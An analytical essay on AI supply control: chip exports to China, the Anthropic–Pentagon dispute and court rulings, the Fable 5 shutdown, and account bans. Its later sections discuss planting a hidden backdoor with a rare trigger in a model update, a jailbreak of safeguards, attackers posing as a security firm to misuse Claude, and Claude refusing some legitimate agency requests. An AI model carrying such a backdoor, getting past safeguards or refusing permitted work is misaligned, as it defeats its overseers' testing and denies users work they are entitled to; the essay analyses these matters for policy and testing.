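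That last point seems to understate the problem. ASML's revenue is a commercial interest, but a government also has a non-commercial interest in controlling its own exporters. European governments had also become more sensitive about American cut-offs since June. FDD, which supports tighter controls, also recommends "prioritizing cooperation over coercion" and keeping unilateral measures as a last resort.

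### The case for keeping China on American technology

Huang's case starts with Huawei, which makes AI chips as well as telecoms equipment. He argues that if American companies can't sell in China, Huawei gets a protected market where it can grow, improve its products and set technical standards before competing abroad. Huang told two House committees that the United States must not repeat "the same mistake we made with 5G", the mobile network technology in which Huawei became a leading supplier. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports these remarks.

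The dependence comes largely from software. Developers write programs for Nvidia's chips using Nvidia's programming tools, and they have to adapt and retest those programs to switch to Huawei's chips. The more programs they have written, the more work it takes to switch. *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026) lists three principles. The first is that America gains when "the world's AI infrastructure is built on American technology". The second is that America should get the most advanced chips first and have access to more of them than any other country.

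Members of the Trump administration back the argument, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). In July 2025, President Trump set up a related programme by executive order to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and data centres to models and applications. The programme is meant for allies and partners, so it mainly concerns whether other countries buy from America or China. A government can support it and still oppose selling anything to China.

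Huang has an obvious interest in the matter, since he has valued China's AI market at $50 billion. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, disagrees with him and wrote in July that America should not sell China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment. Amodei also has an interest, because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who would use those chips.

Current US policy is a compromise. The United States bars sales to China of Nvidia's most advanced chips, the Blackwell generation. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200, a chip from the previous generation, to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act, which Scott also agreed to attach to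 the defence bill, would ban Blackwell-class sales by law for at least 18 months.

### Does denial waste the leverage?

Washington can threaten to remove ASML's engineers from China only while they are still there. Once they leave, China has every reason to train its own engineers and build its own machines. Huang warned that chip bans push Chinese companies to innovate, and the same applies to bans on chipmaking tools.

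Supporters of denial can answer that the leverage is shrinking anyway. Beijing has subsidised its chip industry heavily for nearly a decade. Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, argues that China's own immersion machines are not yet ready for production but that foreign servicing is speeding their development. If so, waiting gives China more time and some help. Chiu adds that existing US export rules offer a response, which weakens the case for a new law but not for denial.

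Suppose a rival needs six more years, at its normal pace, to replace a foreign service, but works one and a half times as fast when it feels threatened. Suppose also that losing the service would stop the rival's machines.

| | Cut-off today | Cut-off in three years | No cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival speeds up only when cut off | 4 years without service; independent in year 4 | 2 years without service; independent in year 5 | Independent in year 6 |
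| Rival has already sped up | 4 years without service; independent in year 4 | 1 year without service; independent in year 4 | Independent in year 4 |

If the rival is not yet hurrying to become independent, an early cut-off makes it independent two years sooner. If it is already working as fast as it can, the supplier gains nothing by waiting except what it can win by threatening a cut-off in the meantime. China looks closer to the second case, since the MATCH Act has been public since April and years of tightening controls have given Chinese companies warning. They may still be able to work harder, though, and the example doesn't hold if local engineers can keep the machines running. Most of the engineers who service these tools in China are Chinese, according to ChinaTalk, and would stay.

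### Is dependence worth anything if nobody uses it?

Dependence gives a supplier leverage only if the rival believes the supplier might cut it off. Nvidia would lose sales by doing so, so a threat from the company is hard to believe. A threat from the US government is more credible, but carrying it out would mean switching to a policy of denial, possibly after the rival has stockpiled. The MATCH Act's sponsors worry about stockpiling even over a few months. The act would require officials to report what they had done to prevent it before they could extend the deadline for allies.

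Chips are also a poor product for this strategy. An H200 in a Chinese data centre keeps working if Washington changes its policy, so the seller's leverage is mostly over future purchases. Access to rented chips is much easier to withdraw, since the operator of a data centre in Malaysia could close a customer's account within minutes. Yet Scott complained at the hearing that Chinese developers were using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, and the AI Overwatch Act targets this practice. Even with rented chips, a developer who had finished training a model could take the weights home, where no one could withdraw them.

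Part of Huang's case doesn't depend on threatening to cut off supply. Every order that goes to Nvidia is one that Huawei doesn't get, which leaves Huawei less money for its next chip. This benefit depends on Chinese buyers being free to choose Nvidia, and their government has limited that freedom. In the quarter that ended on 26 July, H200 shipments to customers based in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Chinese restrictions also stopped the company from selling all the chips that Washington had licensed. Nvidia has since stopped shipping the H200 to China. Beijing seems willing to give up some computing power now in order to depend less on American suppliers later.

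The two policies can also work together. Denying China chipmaking tools would prolong its dependence on American chips, because it would have a stronger reason to buy them if it could not make advanced chips itself. In June, while the administration was licensing H200 sales, Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead. But every H200 sold also gives Chinese developers some of the computing power that the controls on tools are meant to deny them.

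## Does a supplier keep any hold over a model inside a closed network?

A model copied into a closed network keeps running after its supplier and user fall out, much as an exported chip does. Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out in February 2026 over how the US military could use Claude. The resulting lawsuits produced sworn evidence about what a supplier can still do to a copy it has delivered.

### What Anthropic hands over

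The Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025, through platforms owned by Anthropic's partners. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic's role ends when it gives a model to the department or one of its main contractors. After that, Anthropic has no access to the copy, and the copy does not change by itself.

Anthropic can't patch part of a model the way most software companies patch their products, so every new version replaces the whole model. The department and the cloud companies test each version before anyone uses it for real work. They give it prompts that imitate the intended tasks and compare its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Anthropic responds to their feedback but does not run or supervise the tests.

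Claude Gov has fewer protections than the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains both versions to behave in certain ways, and on the commercial version it also runs safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and can intervene. Claude Gov has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.

The remaining protection is a usage policy. The military's version allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a human decision. These limits are purely contractual, and Anthropic cannot directly see whether the department keeps to them.

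A contract can still restrain an organisation that employs lawyers and expects to go to court. The court's findings also cover only what Anthropic itself can do. A contractor that runs the platform may be able to stop the model, and Anthropic could ask it to, as it asked AWS to revoke access in June. A defence contractor would have strong reasons to refuse such a request during a military operation.

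### The fear of a switch-off during an operation

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department wanted Claude on its AI platform, GenAI.mil. The department told Anthropic to drop its usage limits and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 24 February Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

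Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth ordered the designation.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, gave the department's reasons in a four-page memo three days later. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if the company thought someone had crossed its red lines. He also feared that the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and that it might contain hidden biases or back doors.

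Three incidents lay behind this fear:

- **The question about a raid.** An Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Press reports said the company had raised concerns with the software firm Palantir about the capture of Venezuela's president on 3 January, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).
- **The telephone call.** Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call them in real time if it wanted an exception to a red line.
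- **The refused prompts.** In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency.

None of these incidents involved a remote switch. The executive took no further action, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the use in question. A telephone call would have been a request for permission, and Anthropic had no technical means of requiring permission. The CDC was using the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. But the first two incidents support a narrower complaint, that Anthropic wanted a say in some military uses of Claude. A commander could reasonably object to telephoning a company during an operation.

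The evidence against a remote switch comes mostly from two Anthropic officials, who have an obvious interest. But the department ran the models on its own systems, so it was in a good position to contradict the officials, and it offered no evidence that Anthropic could reach the models. It had also audited its existing Anthropic technology for malicious intrusions and did not claim to have found any. Miller and Swift (2026), in *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, reported that Anthropic made the same case to the appeals court in Washington.

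The government then changed its argument. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risks of new versions. By the summer the government's lawyers were telling the California court that real-time access was "not DoW's true concern" and that the danger was a "poisoned" update. Neither side now claims that Anthropic can interfere with a copy of Claude Gov already in use.

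### Two courts and two statutes

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and a different court reviewed each designation. Judge Rita Lin in California set one aside on 27 August. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for the District of Columbia, upheld the other by two votes to one.

| | California court | D.C. Circuit majority |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, on military purchasing | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
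| Who may pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or otherwise "subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or otherwise "manipulate" it |
| Do openly declared limits count? | No, the law is aimed at covert acts | Yes, whatever the motive |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

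Lin held that section 3252 did not cover a supplier that openly insisted on contract terms. The government had not explained why a company that argued in public would turn to secret sabotage. She wrote that many other technology suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having questioned the department and publicly explained its refusal. She also found that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI from another supplier.

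The government's behaviour made its fear harder to believe. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Lin found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company as hostile.

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) relies on the fact that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude. Some block specific tasks, such as making biological or nuclear weapons. Others come from a written constitution that Anthropic uses in training to give Claude general principles, including respect for privacy and political freedom. The majority noted that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the operation abroad had also left the department unsure whether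 Claude would perform when needed.

Anthropic told the court that it had no kill switch. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions were good but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Katsas concluded that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

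The two courts disagreed about whether the laws covered a supplier that sets limits openly, not really about the technology. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. A model that refuses an order may be as useless to a commander as a sabotaged one, but the commander can learn about an announced refusal in advance and use another tool. A hidden defect is a more serious risk because it gives no such warning, yet the majority's reading puts both under the same label.

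In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read "manipulate" in the 2018 law as covering only deliberate subversion and deceit, because the law lists it after sabotage and malicious acts. She thought Congress did not mean to reach "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation. If she is right about that, suppliers will be less willing to put even openly declared limits on military models.

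Supporters of the Pentagon think that would be an improvement. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that filed the only outside brief for the government in the Washington case, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but says a company whose product has become part of military systems cannot also keep "a private veto over lawful operations". It wants people accountable to the public to decide how the country fights. This is a good argument against letting a supplier approve individual missions, but a weaker one against a limit the supplier states before the sale, because the government can refuse to buy.

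On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to hear it, since it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the meantime the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department.

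### The hold over the next version

The D.C. Circuit was right that a supplier has influence over what it delivers next. Suppose Anthropic learned from a newspaper that the department was using Claude Gov for surveillance that Anthropic considered abusive. The copy in use would keep working as before. Anthropic could decline to supply a successor, or train the successor to refuse that kind of work, but the department could test that successor, reject it and stay on the old model. Customers of hosted models can't stay on an old version once the supplier retires it.

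Any refusal that Anthropic trained into the current copy also stays there after delivery, so the supplier's past decisions still constrain the user. But Anthropic had to make those decisions before it knew how the department would use the model, and it cannot tighten or relax them afterwards. If a refusal blocks a legitimate task, the department has to wait for a new model or use a different one.

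The strength of the supplier's hold depends on how much the customer wants the next version. The US government had considerable interest in Anthropic's. In April, weeks after the designations, the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model, and White House officials discussed working together on it, according to the California court. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February meeting.

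The department also had alternatives. Hegseth said at the same meeting that many other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. The order to remove Claude allowed 180 days. A customer that can replace a supplier in six months might miss one or two new versions at most, and its existing copy would keep working until the replacement was ready.

The dispute therefore tested whether a supplier could coerce its customer, and Anthropic failed to do so. The company made two limits a condition of further supply, and the department left rather than accept them. Anthropic did not try to exploit the department's dependence, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help move its systems to another supplier, so a harder bargainer might have done better. But even if the department had agreed, Anthropic would have obtained only a promise about conduct it could not observe.

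### Cloud control and the duty to keep serving

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly keeps the model in the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safeguards, and involves OpenAI employees with security clearances. If so, OpenAI kept more control over its model than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. A company that runs the safeguards can adjust them while the model is in use, and its cleared employees may see misuse that an outside supplier would never hear about.

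In an internal memo that later appeared in the press, Amodei called the agreed safety layer "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so his opinion is not good evidence of how well the safeguards work. The contract would be more useful evidence, specifically its terms on who may change a safeguard, whether the safeguard can block a request during an operation, and what the cleared employees may do if they object. Secrecy rules might also stop those employees from telling anyone outside the project what they had seen.

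The reported arrangement does not fit well with the Pentagon's original fear of remote interference. If that had been its main worry, it would have preferred Anthropic's fixed copies to a model whose supplier runs the safeguards. The disagreement over terms explains the choice better. In January Hegseth had ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services, and Anthropic would not accept it. The department may also have trusted OpenAI more, but trusting a supplier to use its access well does not reduce that access.

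A supplier that can shut off a model may still have no right to do so. The standard disputes clause in US federal contracts requires a contractor to keep performing until a dispute under the contract is resolved. The General Services Administration, which buys software for much of the government, has a similar term for commercial licences. A supplier that thinks an agency has broken the licence must pursue a legal claim and continue the service while it does so.

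These clauses leave some gaps. They bind the company that signs the contract with the government, so a model maker working through Palantir or a cloud company may have different obligations. Some military agreements for new technology also fall outside the usual purchasing rules and set their own terms. But a supplier that cut off the military during a dispute would risk a claim for damages and the loss of future contracts, and it might also face political retaliation. When Trump ordered agencies to drop Anthropic, he threatened the company with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the changeover.

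Federal law therefore gives a supplier much less freedom to withdraw from a government customer than from a hospital or a small business. But the contract clauses do not normally oblige the supplier to develop a better model after the agreement ends, so the next version remains its main source of influence. The Defense Production Act might let the government require that work, but Hegseth only threatened to use it, so no court has had to decide whether the government can use it to make a company train a model without its usual limits.

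### Could testers find a hidden change?

The government's remaining fear is that a supplier could sabotage a new version and get it past the tests. Lin noted that the department had offered nothing to counter Anthropic's evidence that its testing was good enough. That was a sound reason to rule against the government, but it doesn't establish that the tests would catch a determined saboteur. Comparing a model's answers on typical tasks should show whether it has become worse at them or refuses them, but a saboteur would avoid changing how it handles those tasks.

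The chance of detecting a hidden change depends on how often it spoils an answer. Suppose testers try 10,000 realistic prompts and recognise every bad answer they see. If the change spoils one answer in 1,000, they will almost certainly find it. If it spoils one in 100,000, they have about a 10% chance. If it depends on an exact phrase that only the saboteur knows, they will almost never find it with ordinary prompts.

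A closed network also makes sabotage harder because the supplier can't send the model a secret phrase to trigger it. The trigger has to be something that comes up in the model's normal work, such as a date, a place or the name of a weapon. Testers can try many dates and places. Months before the operation, the saboteur has to choose a trigger rare enough for testers to miss but common enough to appear at the right moment.

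Testers are also at a disadvantage because a new Claude model completely replaces the old one, whereas an engineer reviewing a software patch can concentrate on the lines that changed. The new model's weights differ from the old ones for many innocent reasons, so a simple comparison would not show which differences matter. Judge Neomi Rao, who joined the D.C. Circuit majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

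A blind trial could measure how well the department's tests detect sabotage. One team would prepare a set of new model versions and plant hidden changes in some of them. The usual testers would examine all the versions without knowing how many were sabotaged. The trial should record false alarms as well as misses, because testers who rejected every version would catch every sabotaged one but leave the military without a usable model. It should also compare testers who can only send prompts with testers who can examine the weights. Some of the saboteurs should know the test procedure, since a real supplier gets feedback from the tests.

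The trial would have to be fairly large. If testers caught all 10 of 10 sabotaged models, the true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Catching all 60 of 60 would lower that limit to about 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to the kinds of sabotage the planting team had thought of.

If the testers did their job well, the department could rely on its power to reject a bad version, and a supplier could influence the next model only through limits that the customer can find and argue about. If they did it badly, the department would have a problem with every AI supplier, including Anthropic's replacements. The government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other black-box model. With poor testing, changing suppliers would protect the military only if it had good reason to trust the new supplier more.

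## Can a cut-off hit its target?

Anthropic cannot reach a copy of Claude Gov in a closed network, but in June 2026 it could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 within hours. The US government wanted to keep those two models away from foreign spies, but the shutdown left nobody in the world able to use them. Suppliers also make much narrower cut-offs every day, closing individual accounts without interrupting anyone else's service.

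### From release to shutdown in four days

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different protections, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme, could use it. Anthropic sold Fable 5 to the public after training it to refuse dangerous requests and adding safeguard classifiers.

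On Thursday evening Amazon told the administration that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and would not describe the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost Fable 5.

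Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving either of two AI models to foreign nationals anywhere without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's account in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A supplier can often tell roughly where a user is from the network address, but not the user's citizenship. Business customers also pass on requests from their own staff and clients, whom the supplier never deals with directly. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out all users.

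Even if Anthropic could have checked passports, the order would have suited its purpose poorly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic was already blocking foreign adversaries, so the order mostly extended the block to citizens of allied countries and foreigners living in the United States. An American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. A defender of the order could rightly reply that spies get past country blocks with false accounts. A total shutdown does stop those spies, but the order did not ask for one.

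It did cover Anthropic's own foreign staff. Rozenshtein (2026) pointed out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that this could lock out some of the researchers needed to fix the fault.

### How dangerous was the bypass?

Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Administration officials told Fox Business that the workaround opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026). David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A senior official told Politico that the export-control order was a last resort after hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate, according to IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on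 Anthropic*.

Anthropic reran the tests on weaker models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, could all find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could also write the same exploit. If these results are right, an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 on Friday night could have done the same work with another model the next day, and no American order could have withdrawn Kimi.

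Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and its first account was incomplete. Its statement of 12 June mentions only minor, already known vulnerabilities and omits the exploit code, which appears in the account of 30 June. The tests also show only that other models could match what Amazon's researchers obtained. Someone who used the same technique for longer, on harder targets, might have got more out of Fable 5 than a weaker model could provide.

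Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read the Amazon report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's own AI testers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined the old and new safeguards and agreed they were extraordinarily strong.

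The government's evidence is harder to judge because the June letter gave no technical reasons. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call. He pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that makes such evaluations, according to S&P Global (2026). CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong and still considered the remaining risk too high for a model this capable, but nobody outside the government can know that without seeing its assessment. On the public evidence, the jailbreak was a reason to fix the safeguard but only a weak reason to withdraw the model.

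### A better filter, with more false alarms

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. When it blocks a request, Fable 5 tells the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

That figure measures one technique, so it is weak evidence about the next one. The fallback is also odd, because Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could reproduce the findings in Anthropic's own tests. The classifier may still prevent harm by stopping users from pushing Fable 5 beyond what Opus 4.8 can do. But if the technique never gave access to anything beyond that, blocking it made no practical difference to an attacker.

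The new classifier flags more harmless requests from ordinary programmers during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set its filters to block many requests that were probably innocent, which it calls a safety margin. Because of this margin, a jailbreak that gets slightly past the filter tends to reach only harmless material. Anthropic says Amazon's technique was a jailbreak of this kind.

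Because attackers are rare, a classifier's false alarms can far outnumber the attacks it stops. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier blocks 99% of those and 1% of the rest. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 of the 100 from attackers and 9,999 harmless ones, so about 99% of the blocked requests would be harmless. These rates are invented, and Anthropic has not published its own, but any filter for a rare kind of misuse has this problem. Even so, the classifier would block far fewer harmless requests than a suspension, which would block all of them.

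Anthropic could probably have used a cruder filter on the first evening, for instance by sending every request about vulnerabilities to an older model while it investigated. This would have annoyed security researchers but not affected hospitals, schools and most businesses. It isn't clear whether either side proposed such a filter. Officials say the company dismissed them, while a source close to the company says it never refused to fix anything and didn't receive the details it needed to act.

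They also had no agreed standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to justify taking a model offline. Anthropic is now drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. An easy, well-known trick that gives attackers nothing new could look moderately serious if the companies add these scores together, but would score close to zero if they multiply them.

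### The terms of return

The models came back in stages. On 26 June, while Fable 5 stayed off, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes the letter, which reserved the right to change the list "at any time". More than 100 US companies and federal agencies were on the list, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

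This design was more practical than the first order's. Anthropic could check whether an organisation was on a list, and the organisation knew who its employees were. But a list protects only the defenders somebody thought to include. Project Glasswing's international partners were still waiting on 30 June, when the government withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

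Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded three promises. Anthropic would look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce could bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or "should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters. Anthropic's own announcement went into more detail:

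- **Early access.** Government testers get models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's technical staff will work alongside them.
- **Warnings.** Anthropic will tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, let them test its fixes, and show them its threat reports before publication.
- **Research.** It will set up teams and provide computing power for joint work on AI security.
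- **Common standards.** It will help to write a voluntary security and testing standard for the whole industry.

The suspension denied customers access, but for Anthropic it was closer to coercion. The government made a demand, carried out its threat when the company did not comply, and lifted the controls after the company made promises. The pressure appears to have worked, although Anthropic had been cooperating with government testers for nearly two years and might have made many of the same promises anyway. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* reported that it was unclear which changes had satisfied Commerce. The next company therefore cannot tell from this episode what it would have to do to avoid the same treatment.

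Other companies had reason to take the threat seriously. That same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they stay out of the voluntary testing scheme President Trump set up on 2 June. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls that scheme voluntary "in name only".

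### Is using a model an export?

The Commerce Department acted through an "is-informed" letter, which lets the department privately tell a single company that it needs a licence, effective immediately. The department has sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Kessler said the letter to Anthropic had no interagency review and did not need one. A supplier facing a recall under the EU's AI Act would at least have a right to be heard.

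Early commentators had to guess at the legal basis until the letter became public. The letter relied on two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries.

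The military-intelligence rule covers specific countries, but the letter applied to every foreign national. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that reports of the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about foreign spies, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

The larger doubt is whether anyone exported anything. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released". Someone who uses Fable 5 sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the source code or the weights, which stay on the server. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on those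 opinions since.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might argue that access does give away the technology. A rival can put a huge number of questions to a model and train its own on the answers, a method called distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, but the regulations do not treat showing a foreigner the finished program as an export of the code. Rozenshtein suggested another argument, that a particular answer could itself be controlled technology if it contained, for example, information needed for a cyberattack. That seems more promising, but it would support a control on dangerous answers, whereas Lutnick's letter controlled the models.

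Congress had also been working on a bill to give Commerce power over remote access. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) reports that the House passed it by 369 votes to 22 in January, and it was still pending in the Senate when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. The bill suggests that most members thought the department lacked this power, though legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power an agency already has. In November Commerce issued a regulation restricting China's remote access to advanced computing, which Kurland's *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (2026) describes. The regulation covers using powerful computers from a distance, so it leaves open whether querying someone else's model is an export.

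Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued on 23 June and asked a federal judge in Washington to cancel the order. It dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a notice from its lawyers. No judge ruled on the order, so the government can use the same legal theory again. A short cut-off is hard to challenge because the service may be back before a court can hear the case.

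### Closing accounts one at a time

A ban avoids most of these problems. The supplier does not need a licence, a theory of exports or knowledge of anyone's nationality, but it does need to find the right account.

Suppliers use classifiers to flag suspicious requests, and investigators then look for other accounts that behave the same way or share details such as a payment method. In an August 2025 threat report, Anthropic described a criminal who had used its coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including healthcare providers and emergency services, and to write ransom demands. Anthropic closed the accounts, which was a precise response but came after the data had been stolen. It also built a classifier for this kind of activity and passed technical details to the authorities.

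A spying campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 was harder to spot. The attackers, whom Anthropic linked to the Chinese state, targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a few. They split the work into small, harmless-looking tasks and told Claude it was helping a security firm test its clients' defences. Anthropic noticed the campaign in mid-September and spent about ten days mapping it, closing accounts as it identified them. Closing an account takes seconds, so nearly all the delay in a ban comes from detection and investigation.

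Some users expect to be banned and plan for it. OpenAI's June 2025 threat report describes a Russian-speaking malware developer who signed up with temporary email addresses, used each account for one conversation about one small improvement to the code, and then abandoned the account. Each conversation would have seemed unremarkable on its own. OpenAI banned the accounts it found, but the developer had already finished with many of them.

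These reports are a poor source of statistics. OpenAI said in October 2025 that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, but a network can be one person or a large organisation. The companies also choose which cases to describe, and they describe only the ones they caught. Neither that count nor the cases above show how often banned users return. This would be hard to measure, because a banned user who returns undetected looks like a new customer.

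### False accounts by the thousand

The largest known attempts to get around bans were campaigns to copy models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and training their own models on the answers. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. Anthropic doesn't sell to these companies in China, so they reached Claude through resellers. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic closed one account, another replaced it.

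Anthropic competes with all three companies, and its attribution rests on its own data. But the scale explains why such campaigns are hard to detect one account at a time. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts averages fewer than 700 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts, some of which shared payment methods and sent similar requests in coordinated bursts.

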